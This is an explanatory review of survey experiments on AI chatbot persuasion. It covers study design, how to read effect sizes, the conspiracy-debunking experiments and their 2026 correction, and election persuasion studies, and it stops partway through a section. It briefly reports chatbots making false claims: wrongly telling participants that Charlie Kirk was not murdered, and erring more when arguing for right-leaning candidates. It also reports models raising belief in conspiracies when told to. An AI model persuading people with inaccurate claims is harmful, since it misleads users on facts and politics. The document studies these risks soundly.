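# Academic Experiments on How Persuasive AI Chatbots Are, and How They Compare with Developers' Own Tests

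## How the experiments are run and how to read their numbers

AI persuasion experiments measure how much people's opinions change after they talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The chatbots run on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Since 2023, social scientists have connected these commercial models to online surveys and had them argue with participants about immigration, the minimum wage and hundreds of other issues. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The companies that build the models also run their own persuasion tests, often before releasing a new model.

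Almost all the academic studies are survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign survey respondents to groups and give each group something different to read, watch or do. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, differences between the groups' answers then reflect the difference in treatment, plus some random noise.

### From recruitment to debrief

Participants come from survey platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, which pay people to answer questionnaires. New participants read a consent form, answer questions about age, education and politics, and usually take a short writing test. The test screens out people who won't type full sentences, since they couldn't hold much of a conversation with the chatbot. Costello and colleagues turned away 70 people at this step in their first study.

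The participant then reads a statement and gives it a first rating from 0 to 100, where 0 might mean "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". In political studies, the scale runs from disagreement to agreement. Many researchers also ask participants to explain their rating in their own words.

The survey software then randomly assigns the participant to a treatment group or a control group, and the odds need not be even. Costello and colleagues assigned 60% of participants to treatment. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which studied whether chatbots shift opinions the way organized public deliberation does, assigned 75%.

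A chat window that looks like any other chatbot then opens inside the survey. When the participant sends a message, code in the window passes it to the company's model through an API, a paid connection that lets outside software exchange text with the model without access to its inner workings. The code also sends the transcript so far, so that the model can keep track of the conversation, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the participant never sees. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" each user, and added the user's own theory, reasons and rating to the prompt. For a study of immigration policy in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) instructed the model to use eighth-grade language, show signs of active listening and answer likely counterarguments.

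The result is a persuasive dialogue, a conversation of several turns in which the model tries to move the participant toward a stated position. These dialogues are usually short. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a set of studies on warning people in advance, participants had to complete at least three exchanges. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) required at least two turns and allowed up to ten. Their participants averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have been paid the same for stopping after two turns.

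The control group usually has a conversation too, on a subject unrelated to the belief being studied. In *DeliberationBench*, they talked about travel. Costello and colleagues used three topics: the American medical system, experiences with firefighters, and whether dogs are better than cats.

Everyone then rates the original statement again, answers questions about the conversation and reads a debrief on the study or, in the conspiracy experiment, on the limitations of generative AI. Some teams invite participants back between ten days and two months later to repeat the rating.

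### Why an API is enough, and what a study costs

These experiments test how a model's words affect people. Outside researchers can run them through an API, which lets them choose the model, write its instructions, fix the topic and keep every transcript. They cannot see the model's training data or internal calculations, or use versions the company has not released, but they do not need any of these to test one model's effect on one belief.

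The technical work has also become easier. Costello and colleagues had to write code that called OpenAI's API from within Qualtrics, a common survey program. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) presents a ready-made chat window that works with several survey programs and model providers. A researcher enters an API key, types a system prompt and pastes a few lines of code into the survey. The model provider uses the key to bill the researcher's account. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues demonstrated the tool by rebuilding the conspiracy experiment with it.

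Paying participants costs far more than using the model. Chen and colleagues put model use at around $0.05 per conversation, and the full price of a conversation on Prolific at around $2.39, including the participant's payment and the platform's fee. A thousand conversations would therefore cost about $2,400, of which about $50 goes to the AI company. A longer survey or a second round of interviews would raise the total much more than the amount spent on the model. A university department can still afford a sample of several thousand, and samples of that size are now common in this field.

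### Random assignment, control conversations and preregistration

Researchers randomly assign who gets the persuasive conversation so that the two groups are alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If participants chose for themselves, the groups would differ, because those who chose to argue with a chatbot might be more curious or already half inclined to change their minds.

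In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) chose which side a model argued based on the participant's own view, not at random. The models argued for a policy, the liberal side, with participants who opposed it, and against the policy with participants who supported it. Opponents' opinions moved further than supporters' did. Because the sides were not randomly assigned, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the models argued the liberal side better or whether people on the conservative side were easier to move. Their comparison of one model with another does not have this problem, because they assigned the models at random.

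The control conversation accounts for other reasons an answer might change. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, even if nothing has happened in between. Someone who clicked 95 a little carelessly will tend to choose a lower number the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Writing out the reasons for a belief may also weaken it, and so may a ten-minute conversation with a polite, well-informed chatbot on any subject. A control group that goes through all of this except the persuasion will show the same changes, so researchers can subtract them. Some control groups account for fewer of these effects. In the immigration study by Chen and colleagues, the comparison group watched an unrelated video, so the estimate still includes any general effect of chatting with an AI.

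Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. A data set of this kind can be analyzed in many ways, using several outcomes, several rules for excluding inattentive people, and dozens of subgroups. A team that tries enough of them will find something impressive by luck. To preregister a study, the team files a public, dated record of its hypotheses and planned analysis before it collects the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. The team may depart from the plan if it discloses the change. Chen, Kalla and Le, for example, had planned one method of pooling results across issues, switched to another that allowed effects to differ from issue to issue, and reported that the choice made little difference. Preregistration offers much less protection against mistakes in carrying out the plan. The conspiracy study was preregistered but later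 needed a correction because of such a mistake.

### Points, per cent and standard deviations

Suppose a chatbot tries to talk people out of a false belief. In this invented example, the treatment group's average rating on the 0 to 100 scale falls from 80 to 64, while the control group's falls from 80 to 79. The treatment group's average fell by 16 points, but the control group shows that it would have fallen by 1 point anyway, so the effect is 15 points. Suppose also that individual ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, meaning that they typically lie about 25 points from the average. A paper could then report the same effect in three ways.

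| Unit | Calculation (invented figures) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the scale | (80 − 64) − (80 − 79) | 15 points |
| Share of the starting belief | 15 ÷ 80 | about 19% |
| Standard deviations | 15 ÷ 25 | 0.6 SD |

A press release could correctly report either that a chatbot "cuts false belief by a fifth" or that the average participant still thought the claim more likely true than false after the conversation, since 64 is well above the midpoint.

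The percentage drop in belief depends on where people start. A 15-point drop is 38% of a starting belief of 40, but only 19% of a starting belief of 80. The percentage also depends on whether the paper subtracts the change in the control group. The 20% figure is the treated group's drop without that subtraction.

The SD figure depends on how varied the participants are, which researchers can change unintentionally through their choice of whom to admit. In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported an effect of 16.8 points, or 1.15 SD, in their first study (they published corrected data in September 2026). Those figures imply an SD of only about 15 points. That is small for a 100-point scale, mainly because the study kept only people who rated their conspiracy theory above the midpoint, so the starting ratings all fell in the upper half. Had the SD been 25, the same 16.8 points would have been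 about 0.7 SD. Standard deviations are useful for comparing studies that used different scales, but a reader should check how spread out the sample was before treating a large value as a large change of mind.

Percentages are easiest to misread when they compare one treatment with another. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their abstract that prompting methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%. This is a relative increase: the average shift was 8.3 points with a basic prompt and 10.6 points with a prompt that asked for facts and evidence, a gain of about 2.3 points. It does not mean that 27% of people changed their minds or that opinions moved by 27 points.

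"Percentage points" has two meanings in this literature. For Hackenburg and colleagues, a point is one step on the 100-point scale, averaged over everyone. Chen and colleagues used a five-point agreement scale and counted how many people ended up on the supporting side. Their chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, or about 13 more supporters per hundred people. Many small moves across the middle of the scale or a few large ones can produce a result like that, so the two kinds of point cannot be compared directly.

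In practice researchers rarely do the subtraction by hand. They fit a regression of the form

second rating = a + b × treated + c × first rating,

where "treated" is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and b is the effect. Including the first rating removes much of the noise that comes from people holding different views to begin with. Suppose the invented study had 500 people in each group. A plain comparison of second ratings would put the margin of error at about 3.1 points either way. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts it to about 1.9.

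### Experimenter demand and differential dropout

Experimenter demand arises when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The control conversation does not remove it, because participants who have just spent eight minutes hearing why a theory is wrong can easily guess the hoped-for answer when they see the same question again, while those who chatted about firefighters have no such hint.

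The best general evidence suggests that demand effects are a modest problem. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five existing experiments with more than 12,000 participants and gave some of them information about the hypothesis. They concluded that online survey experiments are fairly robust to demand effects. Gaurav Sood, in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggested that this was because many participants never took in the hypothesis and so could not act on it. If he is right, the finding is harder to apply to chatbot experiments, because someone who has typed several replies to a chatbot has probably noticed what it was arguing for.

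One way to check for experimenter demand is to deliberately push participants toward one answer and then toward the other, as De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) do in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They use the gap between the results to set limits on how much demand could have contributed. In the review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, economists judge that good design is normally enough and that such limits work well where doubts remain. A follow-up some weeks later also helps, because the wish to please a researcher has probably weakened by then, although participants may still remember the purpose of the study.

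Differential dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. It happens when people leave one group more often than the other, or when different kinds of people leave each group. In the invented study, if the treatment group began with 1,000 people, the average of 64 could come from 200 stubborn people who stay at 80 and 800 who fall to 60. If half of the stubborn people quit in irritation before the second rating, the average among those who remain is 62.2. The measured effect then rises from 15 points to almost 17 without the chatbot persuading anyone else.

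One remedy is to assume that everyone who left kept their first rating. Filling in 80 for the 100 missing people brings the average back to 64. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with their own data, and their main results held. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of their participants had left after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions.

Losses of that size can do little damage, but follow-ups lose many more people. Of the 5,198 participants in the immigration study by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 completed the survey five weeks later. Costello and colleagues had lost about 32% of the treatment group and 31% of the control group by two months. Similar rates are reassuring, but the people who left one group may still differ from those who left the other. Costello and colleagues therefore also compared treated participants who returned with those who did not, and found no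 significant difference in how strongly they had believed at the start.

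## The conspiracy-belief experiment, its correction and its replications

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret plot of powerful people. Many psychologists have argued that counterevidence does little to change believers' minds because the theories meet a need, such as the need for certainty or a sense of control. Earlier attempts to change these beliefs seemed to support that view. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis, pooled 273 results from almost 28,000 people, and Costello and colleagues put the average effect at just 0.16 standard deviations.

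Costello and colleagues suspected that the earlier attempts had failed because the arguments were too general. Two people who believe the same theory often cite different evidence for it, and both may know more about the subject than a skeptical friend. A standard leaflet answers few of their points, whereas a language model can read each person's reasons and reply to them.

### What the participants did

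The researchers ran Study 1 in January 2024 with American adults who matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 popular conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire. They then described in their own words a theory they found "credible and compelling" and the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed these answers into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded 157 people who named no genuine conspiracy theory, 56 who rated their theory below 50, and 55 whose theory the model had summarized wrongly, which left 774 participants.

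In the treatment group, the software put the participant's written reasons into the system prompt and also sent them as the chat's opening message, so the model's first reply addressed them. Three rounds of exchange followed, taking 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers did not limit the length of replies, and the model often wrote several hundred words at a time, with headings and lists. The control group had a chat in the same format on a neutral topic.

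Study 2 repeated the procedure with a few changes. The researchers dropped the questionnaire, because reading about 15 theories might have prompted people to name one they did not really believe. They also gave participants a definition of a conspiracy theory, and disabled copying and pasting so that participants could not paste in answers written by a chatbot.

### What the 2024 paper reported

| Results as published in 2024 | Study 1 | Study 2 |
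|---|---|---|
| Effect in points (95% confidence interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Effect in SD | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Fall in the treatment group's belief | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group's belief | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Another sample came from Lucid, a company whose respondents mostly take commercial surveys and tend to pay less attention. The effect there was 11.0 points, close to Study 2's, but only 0.53 SD, which implies that the Lucid ratings were more spread out.

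Even with an effect of this size, most people who argued with the chatbot in Study 1 did not come to think their theory false. In the treatment group, 27.4% finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was smaller among people who considered their theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points, with a confidence interval running from almost zero to 11. Belief in politically charged theories fell about as much as belief in others, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for COVID-19 theories.

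The researchers contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, belief in the treatment group was within a point of its level right after the conversation. When Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who did not come back had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

Some of the change extended to theories the chatbot had never discussed. The treatment group's average rating of the other theories on the questionnaire fell by 3.1 points, while the control group's rose by 1.6. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. The shift was larger for theories that a participant had believed at the outset, whose ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group.

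In Study 2, the researchers also asked participants how they intended to behave. After the conversation, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, but few had been willing to begin with. The researchers did not check whether anyone acted on these intentions.

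The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to rate 128 of the model's claims, taken from sample conversations on eleven types of theory. The fact-checker judged 127 (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false. The sample is small, but it covers the main subjects that participants raised. A few participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but there were too few of them for a useful estimate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that models told to argue for a conspiracy theory can also raise belief in it, so the method does not in itself favor the truth.

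### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal looks into a problem. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the paper and the published analysis code had applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public data file. As a result, other researchers had trouble reproducing some of the paper's exact numbers.

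Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported the faults to *Science* themselves the month before, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They also sent the journal a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data. Phelan relayed their statement that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

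On September 29, 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in the public archive Dryad, with a revised abstract.

| | Published in 2024 | Corrected in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Believers after screening, Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Believers after screening, both studies | 2,190 | 2,094 |
| Average reduction in belief | about 20% | about 20% |
| Effect two months later | still present | still present |
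| Belief in unrelated theories | reduced | reduced |

Of the 2,094 people in the corrected data, 2,044 had rated their theory both before and after the conversation, and the primary analyses use only those. A companion package on another archive, Zenodo, contains the recalculated effect for each study and a detailed list of the changes. A net loss of 26 people out of 774 could hardly turn a large effect into a small one, although the correction may have replaced some records as well as removing others. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up study from November, still gave the original effects of 1.15 and 0.79 SD.

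*Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction as of early December 2026, although the Zenodo package contains corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials. Until it does, the claim that the effects kept their size rests on the original team's recalculation.

The best independent support comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own. The article gives no effect sizes, so these replications are evidence that the effect exists but not of how large it is. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun a paper's analysis from its data and code before accepting it, a check that might have caught these faults in 2024.

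### Why the conversations reduce belief

The original experiment compared an unrelated chat with a conversation that combined evidence, a patient and polite partner, a machine that people might see as neutral, and long, fluent replies. Any of these could have lowered participants' ratings of their belief. The measurement could also have mattered, because the statement participants rated often included their own evidence for the theory. Someone might lower the rating after conceding a single detail and still believe the theory.

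In the first of two new experiments, Costello and colleagues assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers to a standard conversation with GPT-4 or to one of seven variants, each changing one feature.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants hear beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants hear that the conversation is a debate | 11.9 |
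| AI has instructions to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The model was still instructed to say that the theory was false, but it then turned to analogies and emotional appeals. In 91% of these conversations, the model used its first message to ask participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

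An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect when the model offered no counterevidence. The November 2026 figure of 3.8 points is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of those points may be ordinary drift between two ratings, since this first experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic.

The six other variants provide limited evidence about why belief fell. Each had between 127 and 164 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The results make it unlikely that apparent neutrality or a friendly framing accounts for most of the fall in belief, but either could still contribute a point or two. The version without evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and step-by-step rebuttals, and replaced them with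 emotional appeals. Its results show that these elements matter as a group, but not which of them matter individually.

When instructed to be brief, the model wrote about 590 words per conversation instead of about 1,230, and made 18 factual claims instead of 26. It mostly cut social and rhetorical material and kept the rebuttals, and belief fell at least as far as with longer replies. Sheer quantity therefore does not seem essential to reducing belief, at least at these lengths.

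The second experiment had 903 participants, used a newer model (GPT-5.2) and added a control conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points after the control. After adjustment for starting belief, the difference was about 13 points, or 0.88 SD. A third group read a single message that the model wrote in response to their stated reasons, and they could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Most of the effect seems to come from a reply that fits the person's own reasons, and the back-and-forth adds at most a moderate amount.

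These variants also suggest that experimenter demand, the wish to please the researchers, was not the main reason participants lowered their ratings. If it were, announcing the AI's aim in advance should have made the fall larger, but the fall was slightly smaller. The model that argued without evidence also told people that their theory was false, which made the hoped-for answer just as obvious, yet ratings fell by less than 4 points. The wish to please might explain a few points of the standard effect, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

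The two changes to the measurement address the worry that people were merely giving up a detail. Belief fell by 13.3 points even when the rated statement contained none of the participant's own evidence. Similarly, among 303 participants in the original 2024 studies whose theory closely matched one on the questionnaire, belief in the questionnaire's fixed statement fell by 12.0 points more than in the control group.

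A typical result of 11 points, however, is an average of substantial drops in some people's ratings and no drop in almost half. After the first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to explain their reaction. Excluding the version without evidence, 584 of the 1,058 people who gave a usable explanation had lowered their rating, and 474 had kept it the same or raised it. Those who lowered it mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. The others complained of thin evidence or of bias in the AI.

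### Whether it matters that the speaker is a machine

People might give way to a chatbot because they think of a computer as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. All 955 participants talked with an AI model that argued against one of their beliefs, which was either a conspiracy theory or a different kind of belief that lacked good evidence. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI tool and others that they were talking with a human expert, and also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like conversational tone. Confidence fell for both kinds of belief, and neither what participants were told nor the tone made a significant difference.

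A model wrote the messages in every case, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. The experiment shows that the arguments can work even when people don't think they are talking to a machine, but it didn't test whether a real expert would do as well.

Trust in AI still seems to make the arguments somewhat more persuasive, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. When Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People one standard deviation below the mean in trust still showed an effect of 10.7 points.

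### Theories tied to prejudice and party

All three original authors took part in the following extensions, so these test new subjects and new models more than they independently check the team's methods.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues chose beliefs that seemed especially hard to change. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six theories about Jews, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. They used a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell 13.1 points more in the treatment group than in a control group that had a conversation about working from home, an effect of 0.64 SD, or 16% of the starting belief.

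The participants' reasons varied widely, as the original team had expected. One of the six conspiracy theories was that Jews are behind a plan to replace white Christians. Among the 112 people who discussed it, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person, so a leaflet could have answered only a fraction of them.

A second comparison group read a short statement, with no counterarguments, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The dialogue reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did, so the statement itself accounted for roughly 4 points. Rabb and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain their result, because the statement should have produced them too. This is good evidence, though perhaps not as conclusive as they suggest. Someone who has spent several minutes arguing may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read a sentence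 or two.

Overall, the dialogue made no significant difference to how favorably participants viewed Jews. Among the 266 people who began with an unfavorable view, it raised favorability by 7.3 points relative to the control conversation, which suggests that false beliefs were supporting part of the prejudice. The most antisemitic participants changed their beliefs somewhat less.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants returned. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the effect remained, based on how far each person's immediate change predicted the change at follow-up. In the dialogue group's raw averages, belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 right after the conversation and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the fall remained. The two figures differ mainly because belief in the comparison groups had also drifted down, which narrowed the gap between them and the dialogue group. By either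 measure, the change was less lasting than in the 2024 study, where the researchers found no significant decay after two months.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Such claims are as much a matter of party loyalty as of evidence. One version of the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's information, and another to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claims more than a control dialogue or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The two versions' effects did not differ significantly, and confidence fell most among the firmest believers.

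### Theories only a few days old

A model can rebut theories about the moon landings because people have collected counterevidence for decades. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an event is so recent that little counterevidence exists. They began one experiment three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and another six days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of these events. Participants talked with versions of Google's Gemini, read a list of 15 checked facts with citations, or debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

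Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversations reduced belief by 7.0 points (0.38 SD) in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points (0.37 SD) in the Kirk experiment, roughly half the usual effect for older theories. Compared with the list of facts, they reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list itself had little effect. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons had most of the effect of a full dialogue. The most likely explanation is that facts need to address the particular reasons a person gives, although the list and the message also differed in length and style.

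In the Trump conversations, the model had less information to work with. It relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older theories, and more on advice to wait for evidence, open questions and reminders to use reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model returned to its usual approach. But it made a serious mistake in 34 of them, wrongly telling people that Kirk had not been murdered. Costello and colleagues kept these conversations in the analysis and found that leaving them out did not substantively change the immediate effects. A model that argues from old training data can be much less accurate about recent news than the 2024 fact-check might suggest.

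The Trump experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers had not preregistered it, and 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, compared with three in the pet chat and none among those reading the list of facts. The main analysis assumes that everyone who quit kept the same belief. Under a harsher assumption about who had quit, the debunking conversation's advantage over the list was no longer certain. The researchers had preregistered the main analyses of the Kirk experiment, and its results held up under the same test.

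After a second assassination attempt on Trump two months later, the researchers surveyed 270 of the believers from the first experiment. Those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment gave weaker evidence that the effect carries over to other beliefs. A month later, participants who had had the debunking conversation were as suspicious as the comparison groups about a new attack, a mass shooting at a Michigan church. They scored 3.3 points lower on other popular conspiracy beliefs, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

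### Who talks to the chatbot, and what a rating means

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take an online survey for money. Costello and colleagues note that people signed up for theirs without knowing it concerned conspiracy theories, and that few left once they found out. But their participants did not match the country as a whole. Fewer were Christian, and 56% had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. The effect was still 7.3 points among participants who said most of the people close to them agreed with the theory, even though beliefs shared by friends and family might be harder to shift.

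The original team also set up debunkbot.com, a public website where anyone can argue with the model. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers the site's first few months, when it had more than 30,000 visitors. Dollman calls the work a replication in the subtitle, but it had no control group or random assignment, so it cannot show what effect the chatbot had. Visitors came of their own accord, most never finished a conversation, and about a third of those who did kept their data private. Those who finished and shared their data were mostly highly educated, and 68% leaned Democratic, while 11.5% leaned Republican.

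Among these visitors, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. A result in the same direction from such a different group is mildly encouraging. But many visitors seem to have been testing the bot or joking with it, and some gave "birds aren't real" as their theory. Dollman also found that the model classified 44% of the longer descriptions as something other than a conspiracy theory.

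The ratings gave further cause for doubt. The most common pattern, seen in 9% of visitors, was to answer 100 both before and after. Another 6% answered 0 both times, so they had no belief for the chatbot to reduce. A further 3% answered 50 both times. They may have been unsure, but the slider starts at 50, so a visitor who clicks straight through records the same answer. Dollman doubts that most people express their confidence accurately as a number between 0 and 100.

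In the paid experiments, attention checks and excluding low ratings remove much of this noise, and random assignment should spread the rest evenly between the groups. A fall from 80 to 66 is good evidence that people in the treatment group became less sure on average. It is weaker evidence about what any one of them now believes, or would say to a friend who shares the theory. The data also still lack the people whose answers would matter most. In 2024, Costello and colleagues wrote that people who take part in conspiracy groups and events still needed to be tested, and thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

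## Experiments on candidates, policies and political action

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could shift people's choices between presidential candidates. Evidence can directly contradict a conspiracy theory, but a choice between candidates also depends on values and party loyalty, and most voters have already heard a good deal from both sides. The senior authors were Rand and Pennycook, who also worked on the conspiracy study.

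### Three national elections

The American experiment ran about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0 to 100 scale, said how likely they were to vote and explained their preference in writing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. The model received the participant's preference and reasons. It also had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They exchanged three rounds of messages with it over about six minutes.

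The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le count 12 models across the three countries, none newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The shifts were much larger outside the United States. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports shifts of about 10 points among Canadians and Poles who had opposed the model's candidate. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report how many people began supporting that candidate.

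| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Time before the election | about two months | last week | last two weeks |
| Shift among opponents (points) | about 2 to 4 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Voters who switched to the model's candidate | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

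In American conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Reports differ on how far the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters. Co-author Gabriela Czarnek says 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, while Waldron gives 1.51. Conversations about the candidates' personalities had less effect than those about policy, and a model that argued for the candidate a participant already supported strengthened that preference only slightly.

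*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the chatbots' effect on voters remained a month later. The effect faded much faster than in the original conspiracy experiment, where belief barely recovered in two months. One plausible reason is that a campaign keeps giving voters arguments for the other side, while few people hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory.

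The researchers also used an AI model to check thousands of the chatbots' claims, after comparing its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate. Politically balanced groups of laypeople also rated the claims and reached the same result, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from bias in the fact-checking model. Pennycook pointed to a similar pattern on social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information, and Czarnek suggested that the models reproduce such imbalances. The study had only one right-leaning candidate per country, so the pattern may reflect what people have written about Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki in particular rather than the general quality of right-leaning material.

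### Why Canadians and Poles moved further

Any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to countries. The most likely explanation is that more of the American participants had already made up their minds. Trump was the Republican nominee for the third election in a row, while Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberal Party for less than two months when Canadians voted. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also suggests that chatbots could matter most where people are still undecided.

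Another experiment, in Massachusetts, supports this explanation. About 500 people talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, on which many voters probably had no settled opinion. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that their views moved by about 10 to 14 points, so Americans are not unusually resistant to chatbots in general. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that, across the experiments, people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

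Advertising follows a similar pattern. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed left-leaning American campaigns' tests of 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 percentage points. In lower-level races, where voters usually know less about the candidates, the average was 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 points in 2018.

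Other facts fit less well. Rafał Trzaskowski had already run for president of Poland in 2020, so voters already knew of him. The Canadian and Polish experiments also took place in the last days of the campaigns, when one might expect opinions to be firmer than two months earlier. The three samples may also have differed in ways unrelated to politics, such as how attentively people read the replies.

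### Seven models and two policies

Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements that other researchers had tested on different participants, whereas Chen, Kalla and Le included a campaign advertisement in their own randomized experiment.

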